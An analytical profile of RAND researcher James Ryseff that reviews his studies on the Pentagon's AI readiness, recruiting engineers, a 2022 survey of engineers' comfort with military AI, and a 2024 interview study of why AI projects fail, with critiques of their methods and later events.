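# James Ryseff: from software engineering to RAND research on AI projects and defense

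## Career: software engineer, then RAND researcher on military AI

James Ryseff is a former software engineer who studies how armed forces and other large organizations adopt artificial intelligence (AI). He does this research at RAND, a US nonprofit research organization that does much of its defense work under government contract. In 2022 he published two reports on software engineers and the Pentagon. He is much better known for a third report, published in 2024, on why AI projects fail, for which RAND researchers interviewed 65 AI experts. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* and other trade-press articles repeated its most quoted figure, that as many as 80 percent of AI projects fail. RAND had cited that figure from other people's research.

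Most of the few available facts about Ryseff's earlier career come from the author's note under his 2020 essay *How to (Actually) Recruit Talent for the AI Challenge* in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security. He has a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and a master's in security studies from Georgetown University. He worked as a software engineer for 13 years at Microsoft, Google, the business-software maker SAP and other companies, and by February 2020 he was a technical analyst at RAND. The note gives no dates for the degrees or jobs and no description of what he built, so it is unclear whether he worked on machine learning (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) before he began to study it.

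Ryseff's last confirmed title is technical analyst, as of February 2020. A July 2026 copy of RAND's author index lists him without a title. The listing is little evidence of where he works now, since the index also includes former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who died in 2021.

### RAND, the Pentagon and Project Maven

RAND does much of its work for the Department of Defense (DoD) through federally funded research and development centers. The government funds these centers under long-term arrangements, and private organizations run them. *About NSRD*, RAND's page on its national security division, lists the sponsors of the center relevant here, the National Defense Research Institute. They include the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense agencies. RAND has three other such centers, including one for the Air Force.

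A RAND study usually starts when an office pays for research on a question it wants answered. RAND puts together the team and publishes the report under its own name, with a standing notice that its publications do not necessarily reflect the sponsor's opinions. This arrangement gives researchers access that outsiders rarely get. It also lets the sponsor choose the question, which is relevant when a RAND report concludes that its sponsor needs more power.

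Ryseff is an author of several studies written for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the DoD office that coordinated military AI from 2018 until a successor absorbed it in 2022. The JAIC's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, came from Project Maven.

Maven began in 2017 with a narrow task. The project used machine learning to partly automate the detection and classification of objects in drone video, according to *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Shanahan had wider ambitions for Maven and wanted it to be the "spark that kindles the flame front of artificial intelligence" across the department.

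Google was one of the contractors. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against the work, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract. This was a new sort of problem for the Pentagon, because many of the people who could do the work worked at a handful of companies where employees could persuade management to give up a defense contract. Ryseff's 2022 survey of software engineers was an attempt to measure whether engineers elsewhere would also refuse.

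### The 2019 study of the Pentagon's readiness for AI

Before the survey, Ryseff co-wrote a broader study, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), which examined how well DoD was placed to build or buy AI, test it, bring it into use and keep it running, all at scale. He is tenth of 24 listed authors, in the middle of an alphabetical run, so the order doesn't show which parts he wrote, and the conclusions are the whole team's.

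Section 238(e) of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy, required the Pentagon's senior official for AI to study the subject. In December 2018, Shanahan asked RAND for an independent assessment with similar aims. The team consulted the congressional staffers who had drafted the text and reduced it to three tasks: describe the state of AI as it relates to DoD, assess DoD's own position, and recommend changes.

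*The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a short brief on the study, recounts that the team never settled on a definition of AI. The law cited as many as five, and the interviewees did not agree on one. The team instead treated AI as a loose family of technologies and judged DoD on six dimensions: organization, advancement (research, prototypes and testing), adoption (buying, fielding and upkeep), innovation, data and talent. Most of the evidence came from 102 interviews, of which 59 were inside DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine with academics. The researchers also used six historical case studies and a literature review.

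In this assessment, DoD was "significantly challenged" on every dimension. Its AI strategy had no baselines or metrics for measuring progress. The JAIC had a mandate to spread AI across the department but lacked the visibility, authority and resources to do it. Testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI systems would perform safely. Data were often missing, and where they existed, people struggled to trace, understand, access or combine them across systems. DoD also had no clear way to develop AI specialists or even keep track of the ones it had.

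The team also estimated when military AI would come into wide use, dividing it into three overlapping categories. Enterprise AI covers office-like tasks such as managing health records at military hospitals, where conditions are calm and a failure may do little harm. Mission-support AI helps people with military work, and Maven is the brief's example. Operational AI is built into weapon systems, which face an adversary, a fast tempo and limited computing power. With sustained investment from 2019, the team expected wide use of enterprise AI within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten, and most operational AI only after ten.

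The middle forecast has held up so far. Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, the US command for the Middle East, used the AI model Claude through the platform during Operation Epic Fury. That was about seven years after the study, which is within the forecast range, but one program is weak evidence for a rule about a whole class.

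The JAIC paid for the study that found it needed more authority. That does not make the finding wrong, and the study also criticized DoD's strategy and testing. But the judgment "significantly challenged" is based on interviews and has no published scale behind it, and the one quantitative part, a review of DoD's AI spending, is in a nonpublic annex. The trade publication Breaking Defense found only one figure for AI-specific activity in the public version, $15 million, or 0.002 percent of the DoD budget. As Breaking Defense pointed out, that figure excludes all the AI work inside larger programs, so it is nearly useless as a total.

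The study made 11 recommendations. The first was to give whoever was responsible for scaling AI enough authority and resources to do it. DoD has since moved somewhat in the opposite direction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes how senior officials demoted a crucial AI office from the senior leadership into the research and development organization. The last recommendation was that DoD should "embrace permeability" by making it easier for AI specialists to move in and out of the department. Ryseff made the same argument under his own name a few weeks later, also using the word "permeability".

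### The 2020 essay on recruiting AI talent

The essay answered a public call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission's co-chairs were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who had set up Project Maven. Among other things, they wanted to know how the government should hire and manage qualified people.

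Ryseff argues that Russia and China mix public and private talent freely. Russian criminal groups lend their best hackers to the state part-time, and the Chinese military counts experts at technology companies as its own assets. He says the Pentagon competes with American companies for the same small pool of engineers and often loses. People who leave government for industry rarely return, and engineers with Silicon Valley experience almost never replace them.

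Ryseff thinks it is a mistake to try harder to keep people, which would be the usual response. Leading software companies have learned that talent comes and goes, he writes, "and that's a good thing". He expects the reply that the Pentagon is different, because short-stay staff would not know its ways and would lack security clearances. He accepts this for battlefield applications and intelligence, but says most military software runs back-office operations much like those of a hospital or a logistics firm, and is "not secret — just proprietary". His whole argument depends on that claim, and he offers no count to support it. Brookings' *Gamechanger*, a case study of AI in the department, gives it some support by stressing how vast the Pentagon's business side is, from finance and procurement to health care and supply chains. Still, unclassified software can be sensitive, since even a routine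 logistics system may reveal which units are about to move.

He then makes three proposals. The first is to move software jobs to the cities where good engineers already live. He says they will go to San Francisco, Seattle, Pittsburgh or Boston but rarely to Washington, so the teams on federal contracts have little practice with methods that industry adopted years ago. His example is cloud computing, in which programs run on large shared banks of remote machines. The best companies had switched a decade earlier. Most of the Pentagon was still only planning to move its programs, without redesigning them, and so would lose most of the benefit. Ryseff adds that software firms believe their best engineers contribute ten or even a hundred times as much as average ones, while a bad one slows everybody who has to build on their code. The multiples are industry lore, and the essay cites no measurement.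 He praises the Army for putting its Futures Command in Austin, Texas, and would go further by placing the staff who write specifications for military software in a city like Seattle.

Ryseff's second proposal is to stop expecting technical staff to spend their whole careers in national security. Managers there often pass over graduates of the top computer science programs because they expect them to leave within a few years. Yet Ryseff notes that the typical employee of the big technology companies has been there for less than three years, and that those companies take people back at any stage. The main obstacle to short stays is the delay before new hires can do useful work. Facebook boasted that new engineers put working code into its product in their first week, whereas a new hire in national security typically waits six months or more for a clearance and then faces further barriers around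 data and tools. A six-month wait takes up a sixth of a three-year stay. Unless the Pentagon shortens the wait, short stays will serve it poorly, and its managers' preference for career staff seems more reasonable than the essay suggests.

The third proposal borrows from open-source software, which anyone may read and improve. Linux and the Apache web server run much of the internet, and many open-source teams are unpaid. Ryseff imagines a military version that would connect volunteers from technology companies with DoD's most capable people, without making the code public. This is the weakest of the three proposals. Companies pay for most of the work on Linux today because they need it for their own products, and few of them have a similar need for Army personnel software. He also assumes that engineers want a worthwhile mission and would find one in defense. That was an open question less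 than two years after the Google protest, and the essay never mentions Maven.

### What has happened to government hiring since

Events in 2025 and 2026 have tested Ryseff's second proposal the most. In December 2025 the federal personnel office announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 engineers and other technologists for two-year terms, with Apple, Google and Nvidia among the partner companies. This is very close to what Ryseff proposed, because the government hires people expecting them to leave and shares staff with industry. However, the program is mainly for people early in their careers, and he wanted the government to hire at every level. Earlier that year the Army had commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve officers. This slightly resembles his volunteer scheme, but he wanted volunteers to write code, and the executives give advice.

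The fate of the government's existing technical teams counts against Ryseff's argument. The Pentagon's Defense Digital Service had brought in engineers from industry for short tours since 2015, well before his essay. In the spring of 2025 nearly all of its staff resigned amid pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Engineers on short tours have little reason to stay through a bad year, and when they all leave at once, the government loses their knowledge. DOGE itself relied heavily on young engineers from the private sector who had short appointments and unusually fast access to government systems, an arrangement close in form to the essay's ideal. Ryseff wanted such people to build better software, but he says little about what else they might do with their access.

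The government also needs someone to check what it buys. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), a ProPublica article, describes a tiny federal office that checked whether cloud services were secure enough for government use. DOGE targeted the office early on. The government also relies on outside assessors, who are paid by the companies they assess. Dudley is skeptical of free help from technology firms too, citing the "free" security upgrades that the Biden administration accepted after a series of cyberattacks. Ryseff had individual volunteers in mind rather than corporate gifts, but some of those volunteers would work for companies that sell to the Pentagon.

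RAND's more recent advice focuses instead on training people beyond the technical specialists. An August 2026 RAND report, covered in Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026), calls for "just-in-time" AI training for officers and warrant officers in critical career fields. The military could do this and also hire engineers for short stays, but the report suggests that the shortage is among people who have to use AI in their ordinary jobs, most of whom will still be in uniform when the engineers have left.

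Later events complicate the essay's opening premise that "talent is everything" in the AI race. Central Command went to war using a commercial AI model on a commercial platform. The engineers who built both worked for the vendors, so the Pentagon benefited from their skill without recruiting them. In that position, it needs more people who can write a sound specification and tell whether a product meets it, and Ryseff's suggestion of desks in Seattle still makes sense for them.

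## The 2022 studies of software engineers and the Pentagon

In January 2020, shortly before Ryseff's essay on recruiting appeared, DoD gave public notice of a survey of the engineers the essay was about. US agencies need clearance from the White House budget office before they put the same questions to ten or more members of the public, so this study is unusually well documented. DoD's application for clearance, the *Supporting Statement*, puts the cost at $650,000 over 18 months. The JAIC and the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank for long-term strategy, funded the study. DoD wrote in the application that Google's engineers had "forced their company to abandon cooperation" on Project Maven, and it feared that a wider split would cut it off from the best people and technology. Most published commentary on the split relied on anecdotes or the writers' preconceptions,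 so DoD wanted a large survey.

Ryseff led the study as principal investigator. The *Supporting Statement* that forms the statistical half of the application lists three RAND colleagues: Eric Landree as co-principal investigator, Madhumita (Bonnie) Ghosh Dastidar as the statistician in charge of the analysis, and Noah Johnson, who would carry it out. RAND published the results in 2022 as *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*.

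### Ten planned groups, three surveyed

Ryseff's recruitment plan, filed under the same title as the later report, set targets for ten groups, only some of which correspond to groups in the finished survey.

| Planned group | Target | Group in the finished survey |
|---|---|---|
| Google employees | 500 | Technology companies (three, unnamed) |
| Microsoft employees | 500 | Technology companies (three, unnamed) |
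| Amazon employees | 500 | Technology companies (three, unnamed) |
| Alumni of top-10 computer science departments | 500 | Alumni |
| Students and faculty of those departments | 100 | None |
| Software engineers in the defense industrial base | 500 | Defense contractors |
| Palantir employees | 200 | No separate group |
| Software engineers at any company | 1,000 | None |
| US adults | 1,000 | None |
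| Aerospace engineers | 200 | None |

The original targets add up to 5,000 people. In July 2020 the Department of Defense still expected 5,210 participants, including 210 for focus groups and the calls to screen people for them. The next application listed 4,210 and no longer mentioned the general public, the first group to be dropped. The survey ran from December 2020 to April 2021 and drew 1,178 responses, according to Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use*, an article on the government-contracting site ExecutiveGov. That is less than a quarter of the original 5,000.

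Losing the comparison groups weakened the survey more than its small sample did. Ryseff wanted to compare people at the big technology companies with ordinary software engineers and ordinary Americans, to find out whether they have special objections to military AI. Without those groups, the survey can compare elite engineers only with defense contractors, who have already chosen military work. If a third of Google's engineers disliked an idea, the survey wouldn't show whether that attitude was particular to Silicon Valley or common among Americans.

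The response rate was also far below the 10 percent the team had assumed. They called that rate standard for web surveys and thought the topic might attract more responses. *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the actual rate as 1.1 percent. At that rate, RAND must have approached more than 100,000 people.

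### What made respondents uncomfortable

RAND gave respondents short scenarios in which the military uses AI and asked how comfortable they were with each. The scenarios varied in how far from the fighting the military used the AI, how much destruction would follow and how closely people supervised the algorithm, according to *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a reprint of RAND's summary by UNDEF, an Argentine defense university. This design separates objections that a single question about "military AI" would lump together, since someone may accept an algorithm that schedules fuel deliveries but refuse one that picks targets.

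Two of the scenarios, both involving lethal force, show the effect of oversight. In one, AI uses lethal force without supervision, and in the other, AI recommends it and a person decides. CSET reports that 71 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force. It also describes the discomfort as uniform, which presumably means that it held across the three groups, including defense contractors, since 29 percent of respondents did not share it. Keeping a person in charge is the Pentagon's usual answer to critics, but the scenario with a human decision-maker still caused significant concern.

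At the other end, respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses. These included auditing financial transactions, helping in natural disasters and planning supply routes, but also using force to intercept unmanned weapons. Shooting down a drone is violent and may happen in the middle of a battle, so their acceptance of it suggests that they object more to machines killing people than to force or the military itself.

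RAND's best-known figure from the survey is that about a third of respondents at the three technology companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. This doesn't conflict with the 71 percent, which covers all respondents and the most extreme case, weapons that act on their own. But a reader who knows only the first figure will underestimate how many engineers object to such weapons.

The engineers viewed threats to the country much like the defense establishment did. Edwards reports that more than 66 percent of each group called cyberattacks a critical threat and more than 75 percent of each regarded China and Russia as serious threats. Nearly 90 percent of participants thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression. These answers predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began ten months after the survey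 ended.

They had much less faith in the people who would give the orders. According to the summary that UNDEF reprinted, technology workers have little trust in elected officials or in the people who run federal agencies, and only slightly more in the chief executives of their own industry. The Pentagon therefore doesn't win over a company's staff by winning over its management. Silicon Valley engineers and the military also rarely meet. Less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 percent of the engineers at defense contractors.

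RAND recommended that DoD look into more joint work on cyberattacks, which the engineers already see as a threat, and more contact between military staff and engineers below management level. It also suggested discussing with engineers how DoD would use AI, starting from the department's own ethical principles, which show that DoD too is uneasy about some uses. These ideas are sensible, but they assume that much of the discomfort comes from unfamiliarity, and an engineer who knows what an autonomous weapon does may object to it more.

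### How far to trust the "no unbridgeable divide" finding

RAND concluded that an unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and DoD "does not appear to exist". The main evidence against this conclusion is how the team found respondents. It used purchased contact lists and targeted advertising, and relied on whoever chose to respond rather than planning a random sample. The team offered no payment because it thought it could not afford enough to attract such well-paid people, so it relied mainly on interest in the topic. This brings in people who already care about military AI, whether they support or oppose it, and leaves out people who are indifferent.

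The invitations may have biased the sample further. RAND's *Reminder Emails*, drafted for Ryseff's signature, told recipients that the JAIC was paying for the study and that DoD would have access to the responses. The emails promised confidentiality and called the survey "your chance to inform important U.S. government policy decisions". An engineer who distrusts the Pentagon has reason to delete such an email. Some angry engineers will have answered because the Pentagon would read their answers, so the direction of the bias is uncertain, but the survey seems more likely to have missed opponents than supporters.

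The team said it would consider weighting the answers so that respondents matched the wider population on known characteristics. Weighting can correct for having too many young engineers, for example, but not for having too few who distrust the government if nobody knows how common that distrust is in the wider population.

The application also understates the margin of error for 100 completed surveys. It gives a margin of five percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 45 to 55 percent around an even split. Five points is the standard error, and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, or about ten points. The mistake probably matters little for the finished survey, which had about 390 people per group if the groups were equal, enough for a margin of about five points. These margins assume random sampling, so they don't account for the main source of error here, the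 99 percent of people who did not reply.

Outsiders have not been able to check the survey responses. Under RAND's data protection plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, the Pentagon client was to receive a copy with identifying details removed. Mehrotra (2023) asked DoD for every response in a freedom-of-information request, *DOD OMB Control No*. Officials had turned away an earlier request by telling the journalist to try again after October 31, 2023, "when the survey concludes", although the fieldwork had ended two and a half years before that date. The request page still showed no substantive reply. The data may no longer exist, because DoD promised in its application to destroy everything the survey collected once RAND had written the final report.

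RAND's catalogue describes the report as covering engineers' "willingness to contribute" to DoD projects, but CSET points out that the scenarios measured engineers' comfort with what the military might do. An engineer can be comfortable with the Army using AI to manage supplies and still turn down a job building it because the pay is worse or the work is dull. Others will work on things that make them uncomfortable. The RAND guide for the planned focus groups did include a question about what would make an engineer want to work on military AI, which is closer to what the Pentagon needed to know.

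*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches in Canada and the United States, uses a more specific question. Students choose among four statements about military work. The mildest is that it does not concern them. The second would rule out teams that serve military contracts directly, the third would rule out teams that might do so indirectly, and the strongest would rule out any company with military business. The students also say which statement they think most job-seeking graduates would choose. The answers are still intentions, but each commits the student to something an employer would notice.

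Ryseff's views before the survey are a better reason for caution in reading the study than his ties to the companies and universities in the plan. He had already argued in print that engineers would find a worthwhile mission in defense, and in the data plan the team hoped the study would "help bridge the gaps" between engineers and the national security community. A team with that aim is likely to read mixed results as a sign that the gaps can be bridged. Two of the three companies, Google and Microsoft, were his former employers, and the University of Illinois, where he studied, was among the ten computer science departments. But any survey of leading AI engineers at the time would have included Google and Microsoft, and the universities came from a U.S. News ranking. His experience may well have improved the scenarios.

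Finding that a divide is not "unbridgeable" is also easy, because few results could have shown that it can never close. And the conclusion depends on what most engineers think, whereas Google gave up Maven after a few thousand of its tens of thousands of employees signed a letter. If a third of the engineers at such a company dislike lethal uses, that is many more people than signed the letter in 2018. Even with a poor sample, the survey establishes fairly well that engineers distinguish between military uses of AI. Self-selection alone would be unlikely to make the same people accept disaster relief and reject unsupervised killing.

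### Comparing the Pentagon's culture with Silicon Valley's

A month after the survey made news, RAND published a companion study, *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022). Voss and Ryseff took official documents that DoD and the software companies use to establish their cultures, mapped the language onto five types of organizational culture, and compared the two sides on each.

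Four of the types are standard in management research. Hierarchy means rules and a chain of command, Adhocracy means experiment and rapid change, Market means competition and results, and Clan means loyalty and teamwork. The fifth, Sense of Duty, covers service and obligation. DoD and Silicon Valley were furthest apart on Sense of Duty and also far apart on Hierarchy, where DoD scored much higher. The companies emphasized Market more, but the gap was fairly small. The two groups showed a "notable degree of convergence" on Adhocracy and were closest on Clan.

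The gaps are roughly what anyone would have guessed. The similarities are more interesting, but the method is weakest there because official documents record how leaders want an organization to look. Voss and Ryseff note that DoD's leaders want a more innovative and agile culture, so their documents would likely be full of the language of innovation whether or not anything had changed. The 2019 RAND study, which relied on interviews, found DoD "significantly challenged" on innovation. Both findings can be true if DoD promotes innovation in its documents but struggles to practice it.

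The match on Clan has a similar problem. An infantry company and a software company can both call themselves a family, even though soldiers are asked to risk their lives for each other and software employees may be laid off. The survey gives another reason for doubt, since technology workers had so little trust in their chief executives. If employees discount what their leaders say, documents those leaders approved are a poor guide to the company's actual culture.

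Voss and Ryseff recommend finding the parts of DoD that already favor Adhocracy and placing compatible people there. The Defense Digital Service was about the closest thing the Pentagon had to such a place, and nearly all of its staff resigned in 2025. They also suggest measuring how the culture changes over time. Repeating the analysis would show whether the language had changed, but it would need to be paired with a more concrete measure, such as how long a team waits for permission to release software.

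### Two other views of the divide

CSET surveyed a similar population before RAND did. In 2019 it asked AI professionals at US companies how they felt about working on DoD-funded projects, and published the results as *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*. According to a news account, 38 percent of the 160 respondents were positive about such work, 39 percent were neutral, and 24 percent, or about 38 people, were negative.

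In an experiment within the survey, respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. When CSET asked for the most convincing reason to refuse DoD-funded work, 59 percent chose causing harm. The next most common worry was a lack of control over things like publication and the project's aims. CSET's questions come closer than RAND's to measuring what people would actually do, but its battlefield example was a contract for augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. RAND asked directly about lethal force, which drew the strongest objections.

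CSET emphasizes how well the two surveys agree. They do agree on the main pattern, which is that most respondents accept military work in general and their objections depend on the use. But this agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both surveys could have missed the same people. CSET's response rate was 1.4 percent, almost as low as RAND's, and people hostile to the Pentagon may tend to ignore surveys about it.

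A paper for the Costs of War project at Brown University goes further than either survey and calls the cultural divide a myth. Ryseff's plan gives that view some support. It describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as companies that do not typically take DoD contracts, yet it also reports that employees at Microsoft and Amazon were pressing their leaders over DoD's use of their products. Microsoft had won the Pentagon's large JEDI cloud-computing contract in October 2019, before the survey began. The divide between the companies and the Pentagon was therefore already narrow, but there could still be a real divide inside the companies, between managers who want the contracts and some of the staff who would have to fulfill them.

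### Google staff and the Pentagon in 2026

Events at Google have since shown what can happen when those two groups disagree. In February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after the Maven protest. In 2026 it signed a new AI deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside Google's AI laboratory. Turner lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, proposed a framework that was never evaluated, and messaged the chief executive directly after others failed to respond. Google signed the deal even though senior managers had insisted that it would not give in.

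Several employees left in protest. Collins (2026) reported in June, in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, that a Google director had resigned over the contracts and called the step "unavoidable". In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) attributes the research engineer Sofia Liguori's October departure from Google DeepMind to the company's current military contracts rather than speculative fears about AI. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) summarizes a BBC report based on interviews with several tech workers, some of whom had recently resigned from Google DeepMind.

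Resigning is a much greater sacrifice than answering a survey, so these cases are stronger evidence of conviction than anything in the surveys. But a handful of departures cannot show whether the share of engineers who object has grown or shrunk since RAND put it at a third, and people who stayed may be content or unable to afford to leave. In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, a July 2026 investigation, examines whether an "increasingly precarious" technology workforce can resist military work.

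Neither of the 2022 studies measured how much power the engineers have. Google backed down in 2018, but in 2026 it kept the contracts and lost some staff. That could happen without any change in engineers' opinions if jobs had become harder to find and management more determined. If objectors resign and Google replaces them with people who don't mind the work, a repeat of Ryseff's survey would also find Google's engineers more comfortable with military AI, even if nobody had changed their mind.

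## The 2024 interview study of why AI projects fail

For his best-known report, Ryseff asked engineers why so many AI projects fail. He wrote *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* with Brandon De Bruhl and Sydne Newberry, and RAND published it on August 13, 2024. RAND did the study for the Department of Defense and finished it that April, according to *AI Development and Agile Practices Clash, Study Finds*, an article on the site of the software company CodeConductor. The article gives Ryseff's title as senior technical policy analyst, a newer title than the one in his 2020 author's note. The Pentagon was spending $1.8 billion a year on military AI at the time, but the study's evidence came from companies and universities.

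The team interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years' experience, according to LeadDev's *Is agile manifesting or preventing AI adoption?* (2024). One industry finding refers to "10 of 50" interviewees, which implies that 50 worked in industry and 15 in academia. RAND used a separate interview template for each group and reported their answers separately.

Failure has a broad meaning in the study. Examples include a model that works but answers the wrong question, one that never gets out of testing and one that the team hands over half finished. In academia, a project could fail by not leading to a publication. The people involved judge whether a project failed, and an outsider couldn't always confirm their judgment from a budget or a schedule.

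### The five causes

RAND describes five causes and calls them "anti-patterns", an engineering term for common practices that reliably go wrong. In the most common one, the people who want a model and the people who build it have different problems in mind. IP Carrier's *More than 80% of AI Projects Fail, Rand Study Finds* (2024) gives RAND's example of business leaders who ask for an algorithm that tells them what to charge. They want the most profitable price, but the data scientists don't know this and build a model that finds the price that sells the most items.

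Suppose an item costs the firm $6, and the firm can sell 100 a day at $8 or 70 a day at $10. The model picks $8, which earns a profit of $200 a day, although $10 would earn $280. The model works as its builders designed it, so their tests won't reveal the mistake. The mistake is easy to make. RAND's own report describes the right price as the one with "the greatest profit margin", but a firm that sold one item a day at $50 would have a large margin and earn only $44 a day. The firm presumably wants the greatest total profit.

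Leaders also move teams to new priorities before the work is finished. One interviewee, quoted in the blog post *AI Apocalypse*, said models are often delivered "as 50 percent of what they could have been". Many leaders expect a project to take weeks when it needs months.

The second cause is missing data. An interviewee said of business leaders, "They think they have great data because they get weekly sales reports." A manager can see from weekly totals whether sales are rising, but a model that predicts what each customer will buy needs data on individual purchases. ITPro repeats another example from the report, an online shop that records which links customers click but not what they searched for or which other items were on the screen. A model trained on those records can't distinguish an item that customers saw and rejected from one they never saw. The shop can't recover what it displayed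 in the past, so the project has to wait until the shop has recorded new data.

Data engineers, whom the report calls "the plumbers of data science", clean and move data. One interviewee said this work makes up 80 percent of AI, a figure unrelated to the report's 80 percent failure rate. *AI Apocalypse* also relays a finding that data engineers change jobs often and that projects lose knowledge and money when they do. In his 2020 essay, Ryseff praised software companies for accepting that talent comes and goes. The interviews point to a drawback that the essay left out, and it would also apply to the short government stays he recommended.

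In the third anti-pattern, people choose a technology because it is new. Many engineers like using the latest techniques even when simpler ones would do, and the result can be hard to maintain or explain. One interviewee said his teams sometimes had to apply AI to data whose handful of obvious patterns could have been captured by "a few simple if-then rules". A shop that wants to flag every order above $1,000 from a new customer needs only one such rule. A machine learning model would cost more to build and might miss some of the orders.

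Weak infrastructure, the fourth cause, can stop a good model from reaching its users. Some interviewees had seen models get stuck in testing because the organization's live systems could not run them. A live model also needs a steady supply of clean, current data, and data engineers need time to build the pipelines that deliver it. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) describes a similar failure in manufacturing. General Motors used design software to produce a seat bracket that was 40 percent lighter and 20 percent stronger than the original. The bracket never went into production because the company's supply chain worked with stamped steel and couldn't handle the new shape.

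Finally, some problems are too hard for AI. Sales pitches and impressive demonstrations inflate senior leaders' expectations, and adapting a model to an organization's own use is often harder than it looks in a demonstration. This cause is the most likely to change as the technology improves, since a problem that was too hard during the interviews may be easy now. The other four causes depend much more on what organizations do.

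RAND treats computing power and the supply of skilled people as special cases, separate from the five main causes of failure. This is a change of emphasis from Ryseff's 2020 essay, which put talent first. According to the interviewees, skilled people often fail because they are working on the wrong problem or with the wrong data.

### How much of the failure is leadership's fault

The report sorts its industry findings into five categories: leadership-driven failures, bottom-up-driven failures (which begin with the technical staff), data-driven failures, underinvestment in infrastructure and immature technology. These categories resemble the five causes but don't match them exactly. Misunderstood problems are mostly leadership-driven, and chasing technology is mostly bottom-up-driven. The leadership category is much wider than misunderstood problems, since it also covers impatience, shifting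 priorities and leaders who are unprepared for the time and cost of "acquiring, cleaning and exploring" their data.

The leadership category is even wider in practice, because leaders also contribute to failures in most of the other categories. They usually set the infrastructure budget, and they may insist on a project that their engineers think is impossible. ITPro uses the if-then example to illustrate chasing new technology, but the interviewee said that someone had instructed his teams to use AI. If the order came from their managers, the example belongs under leadership.

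This overlap makes the report's most striking number hard to interpret. McClure and Gerdau cite RAND as finding that 84 percent of industry interviewees named leadership-driven issues as the primary cause of failure. That would be 42 of 50 people, and no whole number out of 65 rounds to 84 percent, so the figure seems to refer to the industry group alone. But later in the same article, McClure and Gerdau attribute 84 percent of *failures* to leadership, which is a different claim. RAND's figure counts each engineer once, whether they have seen one failed project or 20, so it measures how widely engineers share an opinion, not what share of projects their leaders ruined.

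The label also puts the blame on one side for mistakes that both sides make. In the pricing example, the leaders failed to say they wanted profit, but the data scientists could have asked. A manager telling the same story might call it a failure by the technical staff.

### The trouble with agile development

In agile software development, a team works in short, fixed cycles called sprints, which often last one or two weeks. In each sprint, the team plans a small piece of work, finishes it and shows it to the people who will use it. This works well when the team can estimate how long a piece will take. That is hard at the start of an AI project, because the team has to explore the data before it knows whether they contain anything useful. A team that plans two weeks for this may find on the last day that half the records are unusable, and end the sprint with no finished work to show.

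RAND found that "rigid interpretations" of agile processes suited AI projects badly, a view held by ten of the 50 interviewees. ITPro attributes it to a large number of them. The report recommends that organizations let teams adapt their processes to the work, but it does not recommend giving up agile.

LeadDev describes a case that supports both sides of the argument. Snigdha Satti, a business analyst, worked with a data science team at the publisher News UK that was missing deadlines and had taken on too many tasks. Satti found that AI work doesn't divide easily into one- or two-week pieces, but agile eventually helped the team work out what the business needed and what to do first.

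Misunderstanding is the most common cause of failure RAND found, and regular meetings with users are one of the best ways to catch it. If the data scientists in the pricing example had shown their first results to the business side after two weeks, someone might have noticed that the suggested prices were too low. One interviewee warned that "stakeholders want to be a part of the process" and dislike waiting two weeks for news. The most sensible reading of the finding seems to be that an AI team could drop the fixed deadlines and keep the regular meetings.

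### What the academics said

The academic interviews were about a different kind of failure. A company wants a model that someone will use, but in academia, according to the report, a project that produced no publication "was not perceived as a success". A university team could therefore build something useful and still count it as a failure.

The report's headings for academic research are prestige, improper data structures and publication incentives. According to *AI Apocalypse*, the pressure to publish leads researchers to prefer new but impractical methods to small improvements that might do more good. Many also struggle to get realistic data, so they can't easily find out whether a method would work outside the university. These findings are plausible and familiar, but they come from only about 15 people, too few to show whether the problems differ between fields or types of university.

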